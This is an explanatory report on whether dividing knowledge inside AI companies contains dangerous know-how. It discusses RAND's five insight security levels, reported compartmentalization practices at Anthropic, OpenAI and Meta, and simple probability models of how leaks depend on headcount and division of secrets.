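# Does Dividing Knowledge Inside AI Companies Contain Dangerous Know-How?

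## What is compartmentalization, and what AI know-how is it meant to hold?

Compartmentalization means dividing secret knowledge into parts and limiting each part to a listed group of people. Weapons programmes and intelligence agencies have long relied on it, and ordinary companies use it to guard recipes and manufacturing processes. More recently, the firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have adopted it, partly to keep competitors from copying their methods and partly because some of what their researchers learn could help someone do serious harm. People disagree about whether it helps prevent such harm. Critics expect capable rivals to make the same discoveries anyway, and say that restricting what researchers share with each other slows the work and hides mistakes. Defenders reply that delaying those discoveries by even some months can be worthwhile.

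### Compartments and ordinary confidentiality

Governments rank secrets by level, from confidential to top secret, and a clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with material up to a given level. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines compartmentalization as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than levels alone can. So two people with the same top-secret clearance may know nothing about each other's projects. US rules require three things before a person can see classified information: a finding that the person is eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and need-to-know, which means that the person's own authorized task requires that particular information, whatever their rank.

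Compartmentalization is largely meant to guard against insiders, people with legitimate access who leak, steal or carry away knowledge, deliberately or not. Locks and passwords keep strangers out but do little to stop someone who is allowed in. How much an insider can take depends on how much the organization has let them learn.

Compartmentalization goes further than ordinary confidentiality by dividing a secret among people inside the company. RealClearMarkets' *A Man with Muffin Secrets, But No Job with Them* (2010) describes how the bakery company Bimbo protected the method that gives Thomas' English muffins their air pockets, which supported about $500 million in yearly sales. Bimbo split the secret into the basic recipe, the moisture of the mixture, the equipment and the way of baking. Many employees may have known one or more pieces, but only seven people knew every step.

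One of the seven was Chris Botticella, a vice president who ran the company's Californian bakeries. In March 2009 he signed a confidentiality agreement that barred him from revealing company secrets but left him free to work for a competitor. That October he accepted a job at Hostess, a rival that had once tried to work out the muffin method itself, but he kept attending confidential meetings at Bimbo until January. He denied planning to share what he knew, but Bimbo sued, and a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job, according to FindLaw's *Bimbo Bakeries USA, Inc. v. Botticella* (2010).

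The agreement restricted only what Botticella did with his knowledge, so it protected the recipe only if he kept his word or a judge acted in time. Compartmentalization limits what a person learns in the first place. A baker who had learned only the moisture level could not sell the complete method, whatever he had signed. But dividing the recipe gave no protection against the seven people who knew all of it, so Bimbo had to rely on the courts.

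*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, applies the same idea to an imaginary AI company. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data there, needs to understand how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data mix. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Under need-to-know, her manager asks the head of the recipe team, who sends only a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. Someone who breaks into her account then gets the summary but not the recipe. The example assumes that a summary is all she needs, but without the full recipe she might miss a flaw she would otherwise have spotted, and nobody would find out.

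### Weights, insights and hazardous findings

An AI developer may want to hold several quite different things, and a method that works for one can fail for another.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Because the files are very large, capping the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold them could slow a theft enough for someone to notice. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began using such caps, which it called preliminary, when it tightened security around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It also required two people to authorize access to the weights. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes in all, copying it out under a cap of one megabyte per second would take about 23 days of unbroken traffic. A page of text, at a few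 kilobytes, would take less than a hundredth of a second under the same cap.

The page of text is closer to what RAND calls an algorithmic insight, a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include new model architectures, ways of cleaning training data, methods for adjusting a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. They exclude weights, raw datasets and anything already public. In an earlier study, RAND recommended keeping weights only on servers, which prevents every attack through an employee's own device. The same rule can't be applied to insights, because developers have the code on their hard drives, colleagues discuss the insights in chat messages and design documents, and the people who worked on them remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider complete isolation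 of insights extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

Securing model weights and securing algorithmic secrets overlap slightly, since weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. They are still different problems, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists them as separate research questions.

Stolen weights and stolen insights are also useful to a thief in different ways. With the weights, a thief can run the model, adapt it and profit from it immediately, without doing any research. An insight produces nothing until someone applies it, which takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, but people with those resources can keep reusing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the method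 before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

Other findings are hazardous in themselves. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided to publish neither the methods nor the exact dates of discovery. Such a result does not improve any AI system, so it is not an algorithmic insight in RAND's sense, and a hostile user might not need any AI company's weights to exploit it. The danger shrinks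 as banks, governments and everyone else move to the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The findings need to stay secret only until the defenders have moved, which is much less demanding than keeping them secret permanently.

Locking up the notes may not be enough even for that long, because a model that helped find a weakness might help find it again. Containing a dangerous finding can therefore depend on securing the model's weights. For this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI also tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

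### What makes an insight hard to hold

Some insights are much harder to protect than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect, and two that determine how much an outsider would gain from it. They drew on a workshop with twenty specialists, follow-up interviews and a literature scan. Their list is the most careful breakdown available, but it rests on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how much each property matters.

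The size of a piece of know-how affects how easily an employee can take it out of the company. Researchers found that some language models reason better when the prompt includes the words "let's think step by step", which an employee can remember without trying. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which no one memorizes.

The second property is how many people need the insight for their work. A better way of managing a model's memory while it serves customers is useless until it reaches the engineers who run the servers, and each of them is another person who could be bribed, tricked or hired away. A rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more data might stay with the few people who plan the large training runs.

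Medium matters because each form of an insight can be stolen in a different way. A training recipe usually exists at once as code, internal documents and its developers' knowledge. A thief can copy the code, steal the documents or get a developer talking at a conference, so a company that blocks only two of these routes leaves the recipe exposed.

The last of the four is observability, or what outsiders can infer from the product itself. Compartments inside a company cannot protect an insight that customers can see. Once a company sells a model that visibly works through a problem before it answers, every competitor knows that such models are possible and worth building. Response times and benchmark scores can reveal part of an architecture, but a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no trace.

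An insight's value depends on its transferability and its shelf life. Transferability is how easily the insight can be applied to other models, tasks and hardware. Human-feedback training works on almost any large language model, whereas code tuned to the memory layout of one chip may be worth little to a company that uses another. Shelf life is how long the insight remains an advantage. The advantage can end when something better replaces the insight. In January 2020 researchers published rules for how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power, and in March 2022 another team showed that developers should spend more of a fixed budget on data than was customary. If the 2020 rules had been secret, someone who stole them in 2022 would have gotten outdated advice. The advantage can also end through independent discovery, when someone else reaches the same result without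 access to the secret.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A company therefore cannot protect only its two or three best ideas and leave everything else open. This is the main reason the RAND study makes compartments the central principle of its five levels of protection.

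Compartmentalization is poorly suited to tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down, such as knowing which odd wobble in a training run means a bug and which will pass, or which published trick never works at scale. The RAND study mentions tacit knowledge only as one of the places where an insight can reside. A thief with the full documents may still fail because they lack the skill, which slows the spread of know-how even without security measures. But an experienced researcher who leaves for a competitor takes the skill along, and no scan of outgoing files will detect it. Compartments can limit how many people acquire the skill, but they cannot remove it from those who already have it.

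### Dangerous is not the same as valuable

The term "sensitive" know-how often covers both secrets whose loss would cost a company money and secrets whose spread would put other people at risk. A method that halves the cost of running a chatbot may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to its owner, but if it leaked, the result would mostly be cheaper chatbots. A technique that makes a biological weapon easier to build could have almost no market value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds. When a general improvement spreads, the company that developed it typically loses, but whether society also loses is, they write, "a complex and highly contested question". They are more worried about cheap methods applied after training, because a small group could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download.

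The same rules often protect both kinds of know-how, because the same researchers produce both on the same computers. The RAND controls depend on how capable the expected thief is, so they look alike whether the company fears a competitor or a terrorist. Anthropic justified its 2025 controls on model weights by the risk of misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but those controls also protect its main product. The RAND study suggests several ways to divide knowledge, including separating general techniques from those specific to dangerous capabilities. Without that separation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given restriction is meant to protect commercial secrets or contain dangerous know-how. Keeping a commercial lead for a year does not show that a company has kept dangerous know-how from spreading.

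### Delay, cost and missed errors

Permanent secrecy is rare, so the sensible way to measure containment is by how much later other capable actors obtain the know-how than they would have without compartments. A rival gets it through a leak or theft or by working it out alone, whichever comes first, and compartments mainly delay leaks and theft. If a secret would leak after four months and a rival would discover it alone after ten, compartments that postpone the leak by twenty months delay the rival by only six. Whether six months is enough depends on what the delay is for. It might be enough to replace a vulnerable encryption system, but it would do little against a weapon for which there is no defence.

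The delay has to be weighed against the burden on research. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written with the US Department of Energy's classification officers in mind, lists costs that appear in a budget, including salaries, physical security, background investigations and the extra expense of working in secure areas. The larger part of the burden probably goes unrecorded, because it consists of duplicated experiments, days spent waiting for permission, and conversations that never took place.

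Missed errors are a separate loss, since a project can run on schedule and still be wrong. The same chapter cites the British navy, which chose a system for aiming its ships' guns in 1912 and 1913. According to one historian, the secrecy around that choice led the navy to pick the inferior design, and it suffered for this at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Compartmentalization does this kind of damage when it excludes the one person who would have objected. Missed errors are the hardest of the three quantities to measure, because an error that nobody catches leaves no record until something fails.

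## How do AI companies divide knowledge today?

AI companies disclose little about which employees can see what information, since a detailed account would show a thief whom to approach. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists citing anonymous sources and from a few on-the-record statements. Anthropic appears to divide knowledge by technique and OpenAI by project, while Meta appears to have given one laboratory its own building.

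### Secret techniques at Anthropic

In the 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive how the company had kept its model architecture from leaking. Amodei answered that Anthropic had some architectural innovations that make training more efficient, which it calls compute multipliers because halving the computing power a training run needs has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Anthropic tells an employee about a given multiplier only if that employee needs it, so very few people could leak all the multipliers, though more could leak one. Amodei said that Anthropic had introduced this practice over the previous few months, called it the standard strategy of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and urged other companies to copy it.

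Amodei's reason was that some of the secrets are as short as a one-line equation, so the best protection is to limit how many people know them. He told Patel that if everyone in a company of 1,000 knows every secret, there will be a leaker, and "I guarantee you have a spy". This was a rule of thumb, not based on a count of leaks, and Anthropic then had far fewer than 1,000 people. Amodei said Anthropic wanted an attack on it to cost more than training a comparable model from scratch, but had not reached that point. He also said that a state would succeed in stealing the weights if it made doing so its top priority.

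This description of the company's security comes from its chief executive, so it is authoritative about the policy but weaker evidence of how well the policy works. It is also three years old. More recently, according to a November 2026 Financial Times article summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper on the record that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk.

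In a securities filing before it listed its shares that month, Anthropic stated that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. Vetting is meant to keep such applicants out. Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed groups might pressure staff after they join. Unlike the report of false identities, this warning may be precautionary, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such a filing.

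### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI's practice is called tenting. The Financial Times described it in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's summary of that article, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), reports that only team members whom OpenAI has "read in" to a project can access information about it. "Read in" is an intelligence term for formally admitting someone to a secret.

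While developing o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, OpenAI used a "tent" in 2024 to keep the project's code, data and even conversations from other teams. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, citing the Financial Times, reports that only employees cleared for the project, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it in shared office space.

These changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities. Tents don't prevent distillation, because it requires only the answers that the finished product gives its users. OpenAI added separate safeguards against it. The company also installed fingerprint scanners, moved its most sensitive technology to computers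 that never connect to the internet, and blocked its other internal systems from connecting to outside networks without explicit approval.

Some staff found the early tents very hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Suppose an engineer preparing servers for a new model needs to know only how much memory it will use. If there is a single boundary around the whole project, its manager must either keep the engineer out, which delays the servers, or let the engineer in, which also reveals the training method. The Financial Times's source said that OpenAI had since improved matters, so that more people were "being read in on the things they need to be" without learning the rest. This is closer to strict need-to-know, but it takes more administration because someone must decide who gets each piece of a project.

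SiliconANGLE and McKay both rely on the Financial Times, so their agreement does not confirm the story. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, gave a separate account under his own name, which Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* summarizes. He worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, while it grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000. Nearly all internal communication ran through the chat service Slack, in separate workspaces with layers of permissions. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it to staff.

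French-Owen also recalled that three or four rival prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, were circulating before the company chose to launch one. Gizmodo attributes such duplication to small groups starting work without asking permission, rather than to secrecy.

### One repository for most of the code

Tenting covered selected projects, but much of OpenAI's other work seems to have stayed open to a large part of the company. In November 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) described years of internal warnings. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared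 more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), AsiaOne's reprint of the same story, reports that the five people traced part of the problem to how OpenAI stored its code. Most of it sat in a single repository, or monorepo, so anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The contents were so dense and complicated that they may have put off some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search through that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code.

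Companies choose monorepos so that engineers can work across many programs without asking for access to each. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) points out that monorepos do not isolate projects as separate repositories would. It also reports that outside security researchers reached OpenAI's monorepo through an employee's account, but stopped before reading any source code.

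OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It added that the monorepo excludes the critical details of its models, such as the weights, and some of its code. One of the five people agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts could be largely true. The five people mostly described how OpenAI stored things in the past, while the company described the present. "Much" of the most sensitive work also does not mean all of it. And the two sides may define "sensitive" differently. OpenAI might not consider a small efficiency trick in ordinary training code a critical detail, even though a competitor could gain a good deal from it.

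OpenAI has since put considerable effort into the problem. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, had recently taken over a project to secure the company's internal systems. One of them said he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. If that is right, the size of the move suggests that the company still had a lot to fix. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

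### A closed building at Meta

Meta reportedly houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Constantin takes this from the same Financial Times article, which cites a person familiar with each company's plans.

A closed building keeps the lab's conversations and whiteboards away from the rest of Meta. It does not by itself limit what members of the lab learn from each other, so a researcher who left for a competitor could take whatever the group had discussed. An employee in another building could also still open the lab's files, unless Meta also restricts them. OpenAI now uses both kinds of boundary. Its offices have "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules.

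### RAND's five levels

These arrangements are hard to compare because one company has described a rule about techniques and another has restricted physical access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide a common scale of five insight security levels. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop an attacker of a given strength.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | People | Time | Budget |
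|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state groups in routine operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

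The numbers at level 3 describe the crime syndicate. An insider has much less money and expertise but starts with access, and the RAND team judged that stopping either one takes a similar investment. The team says the measures for levels 1 to 4 will "likely" work. For level 5, it says only that a system could plausibly stop most such operations.

RAND follows Dr. Chen, the researcher with a question about another team's training recipe, through all five levels. The open chat channel comes before level 1, which adds ordinary good practice, including a second proof of identity at login, protected laptops and encrypted messages that the company logs. Level 1 protects the company from outsiders but has no compartments, so any employee, including Dr. Chen, can still open the recipe team's files and read the whole recipe. An attacker who steals any employee's password can do the same.

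Restrictions on access begin at level 2, where they are a custom. The recipe team opens its files only to its own members and to people with an explicit need. Dr. Chen now has to ask through her manager and gets only the summary. The restriction depends on the judgement of the head of the recipe team, who decides what to send and could still send everything when in a hurry.

At level 3, the company writes its boundaries down and has its computers enforce them. Each compartment gets a codeword that doesn't reveal its contents. The recipe team becomes ALPINE and Dr. Chen's team SUMMIT, and employees sign a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment. The person responsible for ALPINE must now authorize the disclosure. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings, then sends it through a channel that logs the transfer and labels the file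 with its origin. Because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before, the monitoring system raises an alert. Such alerts are useful against a patient insider, who might make small requests to one compartment after another that would look suspicious only when seen together.

At Level 4, every compartment has its own encryption keys. Two authorized people in ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request. A specially protected transfer system then adds a mark unique to the recipient to the summary and re-encrypts it from ALPINE's keys to SUMMIT's. If Dr. Chen writes a memo that draws on the summary, the operating system tags the memo too and blocks her from exporting it. An intruder with full control of every SUMMIT server still couldn't read ALPINE's files. If the summary turned up at a competitor, investigators could trace it to a recipient and a date.

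This tracking covers files, but not what Dr. Chen remembers and might repeat outside work. Partly for that reason, level 4 also requires employees to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit publications for review and be searched when they leave a secure workspace.

By level 5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes to administrators who are allowed to handle the records of such requests but not their technical content. In ALPINE's own isolated building, two researchers prepare the summary and a security officer reviews it. Staff then carry it on a removable drive to a designated handover point, where a two-person rule applies, and wipe the drive afterwards. No network connects the two compartments. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone moving between them must first wait out a cooling-off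 period. Staff may not work on the insights from home, and a company might require them to live on or next to the site. The compartments buy from different suppliers so that one sabotaged product does not expose them all.

From level 2 upward, Dr. Chen receives much the same facts. The higher levels make it harder for a colleague to give her too much, and harder for someone who has broken into her team's systems to reach the recipe. They also involve more people. Her question passes through two managers at level 2, but at level 5 it needs an administrator, two researchers and a security officer before anyone hands over a drive, and she has to start again if the summary prompts a further question. The scenarios include no waiting times, so they show where delays would arise but not how long they would be.

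Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to add little burden. Level 3 would noticeably constrain daily work, but defence contractors and other regulated companies already follow similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change fundamentally how an AI company operates, and some of the measures might be impossible without government help. The RAND team considers the level 5 ban on belonging to several top compartments particularly difficult, because AI researchers often need to combine insights from different areas.

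Each company decides where to draw the boundaries. It might separate new architectures from methods of processing training data, research prototypes from the systems that serve customers, or existing capabilities from plans for future research. Each choice makes some questions easy to ask, while others, like Dr. Chen's, take longer.

### Where the companies fall on the scale

None of the three companies fits neatly on one level. A tent with a list of admitted staff and barriers around code and data resembles level 3. OpenAI also reportedly has some offline systems, and isolated networks for work on insights appear in the RAND scheme only at level 4. But a repository that everyone with code access can read belongs at level 1, if the five people described it correctly. The levels are cumulative, so a company reaches level 3 only if it also meets everything in levels 1 and 2. Any valuable know-how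 in the repository would have had only level 1 protection, however strict the tents were. If OpenAI is right that the best insights are elsewhere, the open repository is a much smaller weakness.

Anthropic's rule about compute multipliers, as Amodei described it in 2023, meets the central requirement of level 2. Amodei did not say whether software enforced the rule, as level 3 would require. Meta's closed building somewhat resembles the isolated facilities of level 5, but a lab could have such a building without the internal boundaries that level 2 requires.

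Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading AI developers might already be taking the measures in the lower levels. The Reuters account gives some reason to doubt this, at least for need-to-know restrictions. Sharing freely is convenient, and it is easier for a company to buy encryption and fingerprint scanners than to persuade thousands of engineers to stop reading each other's code.

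### The panel behind the scale

The twenty specialists behind the RAND study also helped set the levels. Ten attended the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. Participants rated how feasible each kind of attack was for attackers of different strengths, and how much security measures could reduce the danger. The RAND team compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict, and adjusted those levels. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and collected comments on a draft from the participants and from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers.

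Most of the twenty were security specialists. RAND lists four under security engineering, four under security leadership, three under hardware security and three under human intelligence, which involves recruiting and manipulating people. Two managed security products, and one each specialized in supply-chain attacks and radio attacks. Only one is listed under AI research and one under AI safety, although some participants had more than one specialty. The panel was therefore better suited to judging how a thief might get in than to judging what a research team loses when Dr. Chen cannot talk to the people who wrote the recipe. The study also did not test an attack on a company with level 3 or level 4 compartments, so the claim that a level will "likely" stop a given attacker is a forecast.

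The participants strongly agreed that protecting insights requires fairly sophisticated compartments, and that insiders and human intelligence operations are among the main dangers. Their agreement is some evidence for these claims, because they have experience of attack and defence. It would be stronger evidence if the panel had included more researchers who would have to work under the rules.

Experts agreed less about the expensive measures. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, or shielding against stray electronic signals, was necessary or worth the money. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered such protections essential against a hostile state. Measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture were highly controversial. Even so, both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would cost a great deal. They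 differed over whether the protection was worth the disruption in a particular organization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to settle this or estimate how much harm the theft of any given insight would do. A company can use their levels to work out what it would take to stop a certain attacker, but it needs other evidence to decide whether doing so is worthwhile.

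## How much can dividing knowledge reduce leaks in principle?

Simple arithmetic shows how much compartments can protect a secret, and under what conditions. Suppose 300 people at an AI company know a secret training recipe, and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in any given year, whether by taking a bribe, talking carelessly or moving to a competitor. Both numbers are illustrative. If people leak independently, the chance that at least one of N people leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each person's chance. For these 300 people, this is about 45%. Because everyone knows the whole recipe, one leak is enough to expose all of it.

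### Five parts instead of one

If the company instead divides the recipe into five parts, with 60 people holding each, the chance that a given part leaks within a year is about 11%. A rival who wants the whole recipe needs all five parts to leak, and the chance of that is about one in 54,000. All five leaks would also have to reach the same rival.

The chance of losing at least one part is still 45%, because the same 300 people still know something and are as likely to leak as before. In this model, compartments reduce how much each leak reveals but not how often leaks happen. Fletcher Prouty knew compartmentalization first-hand as the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s. Hagen writes in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that one purpose of dividing plans in Prouty's time was to limit how damaging any one leak could be.

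Dividing the recipe into five parts would raise the average time before all of it leaks from 20 months to about 19 years. But rivals would probably work out the recipe for themselves long before then, so no AI company could count on a delay that long.

The 0.002% figure also assumes that a rival can do nothing with four of the five parts. A capable competitor might need only three and work out the rest, which raises the yearly risk to 1.2%. Or one part, such as a new training method, may account for most of the value, while the other four are routine engineering. Then the risk that the method leaks falls only from 45% to 11%, entirely because 60 people know it instead of 300. Some insights, like Amodei's one-line equations, can't be divided at all.

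### People and systems that reach everything

Someone usually has to understand how the parts fit together. If 15 of the 300 people know all five parts, they alone create a risk of total loss of about 3% a year. That is a fifteenth of the original risk, but about 1,600 times the risk without them. Dividing the recipe into ten parts instead of five would barely change the 3%, but reducing the number of people who know the whole recipe from 15 to ten would lower it to 2%.

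In many companies, such access comes with seniority. Zabojnik (2002), in *A Theory of Trade Secrets in Firms*, assumes that each manager can access the secrets of their own level and every level below. A strict need-to-know rule is meant to prevent this, but a research director who must choose between two methods needs to know both.

The people with the widest access may also be the ones rivals most want to hire. *Knowledge protection in firms*, a 2018 study of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory, describes Google's habit of sharing almost everything with its staff. In 2017 Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken more than 14,000 documents just before leaving to start a company that Uber later bought. Levandowski had helped lead Google's self-driving car project, so even a strict need-to-know rule would probably have let him see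 much of its work.

Shared computer systems can undo the division more thoroughly than people do. Suppose one administrator's account opens all five parts, and an intruder has a 10% chance of taking it over in a given year. The yearly risk of total loss is then at least 10%, however carefully the company divides its staff. If every employee's account opens everything, the risk returns to 45%, because any one of 300 people can again leak the whole recipe. The five people who spoke to Reuters described a shared code repository at OpenAI that had this weakness for whatever it contained. An AI assistant with permission to read every team's files could create the same problem.

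The risks also grow at different speeds, so an arrangement that looks safe for a year may not be safe for five.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing what the rival needs in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 people know the whole recipe | 45% | 95% |
| Five parts, and the rival needs all of them | 0.002% | 2% |
| Five parts, and the rival needs any three | 1.2% | 41% |
| Five parts, and the rival needs one particular part | 11% | 45% |
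| Five parts, all needed, but 15 people know everything | 3% | 15% |
| Five parts, all needed, but one vulnerable account opens everything | 10% | 42% |

### How often do people leak?

Nobody has a reliable figure for p. Grimes (2016) made the best-known attempt to estimate it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, where he wanted to know whether thousands of scientists could keep a hoax secret. His model resembles the undivided recipe because he assumed that any one leak exposes everything.

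Grimes estimated leak rates from three secrets that had come out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated even after penicillin became available. The third was unsound forensic work in the FBI's laboratory, which an FBI scientist exposed. For each, Grimes estimated how many people could have known and how long the secret had lasted. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest leak rate that met this assumption.

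He estimated the chance that any one person would leak in a given year at about 4 in a million for PRISM and for Tuskegee, and about 245 in a million for the FBI. Among 300 people, the yearly chance of a leak would be 0.1% at the lower rate and 7% at the higher one, instead of 45%.

The estimates depend heavily on the headcounts. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. He knew this was far too many, but chose it because a higher headcount gives a lower, more cautious estimate of the leak rate. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the true number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 60 people had known, Grimes's method would give a leak rate of 0.2%, 500 times higher than his estimate.

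Compartments make the counting even harder, because many participants in a secret project may not know its full extent or purpose, a point Hagen cites from the philosopher M Dentith. In all three cases, someone who worked in or for the institution found out what others were doing, and no participant confessed. The relevant number is therefore how many people were in a position to find out, and an institution's total staff is a poor guide to that.

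The choice of cases could bias the estimate the other way. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did, so the true rate might be lower. Grimes acknowledged this problem but thought his generous headcounts more than offset it. He may be right, but three dissimilar cases, with the highest rate sixty times the lowest, are too little evidence to tell.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. A reader posting as nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that some of its curves showed the chance of exposure falling as the people involved died, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes fixed the equations in *Correction* (2016), about five weeks after publication. The error did not affect his results for groups of constant size.

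Grimes measured public exposure, but an AI company also has to worry about spies, who try to avoid publicity. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union for years before he confessed, and a method based on public scandals would have counted those as years without a leak. Tacit knowledge can also leak openly when someone changes jobs. Suppose each of the 300 people has a 5% chance each year of joining the same rival and sharing what they know. Under the five-part division, the rival would have a 79% chance of getting every part within a year. Compartments protect well against rare leaks, but much less against a steady flow of departing staff.

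Uncertainty about p matters less when comparing two ways of organizing the same staff. As long as leaks are rare, cutting the number of people who know a given part from 300 to 60 reduces the risk that it leaks roughly four- or fivefold, whatever the exact rate. But a company needs an estimate of the rate to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who should know everything?

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to Organize Crime*, asked how a secret organization should divide knowledge among its members. In their model, one member can give a second member compromising information about themselves, such as an address or evidence of a crime. The second member can then use it against the first, which makes the first more likely to do their share of the work. But if the police catch the second member, they also catch the first.

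In an earlier version of the paper, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) illustrate the trade-off with four criminals. Each criminal who gives someone else a hold over them adds 1 to the group's gains, and each arrest reduces those gains by 2. A and B each have a one-in-four chance of arrest. If A confides in B, A is also arrested when the police catch B but would otherwise have missed A. The probability of this is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16, so the expected loss is 3/8. Confiding is worthwhile because this loss is smaller than the gain of 1.

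Now suppose C and D are more exposed, each with a 1/2 chance of arrest. If they confide in each other, the expected loss is 1/2 each. If they confide in A and B instead, it is slightly lower, at 7/16, because A and B are less likely to be arrested. A and B then become a hub that knows about everyone. If C and D's chance of arrest were below 7/16, the group would do better with two separate pairs.

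The full model gives a similar result for larger groups. When everyone is about equally likely to be caught, the best arrangement is either no sharing or isolated pairs. When their risks differ widely, one or two of the safest members should hold the information about those in most danger, while members in between may still do better in pairs.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest that similar reasoning could apply to firms that fear rivals will poach well-informed staff. It doesn't carry over exactly, because their criminals share information to keep each other in line, whereas researchers need it to do their work, and few research projects could run in isolated pairs. But who belongs to the hub matters in a company too. If the 15 people who know the whole recipe are unusually trustworthy, and each has a 0.05% chance of leaking it in a year, the risk of total loss from them falls from 3% to about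 0.7%.

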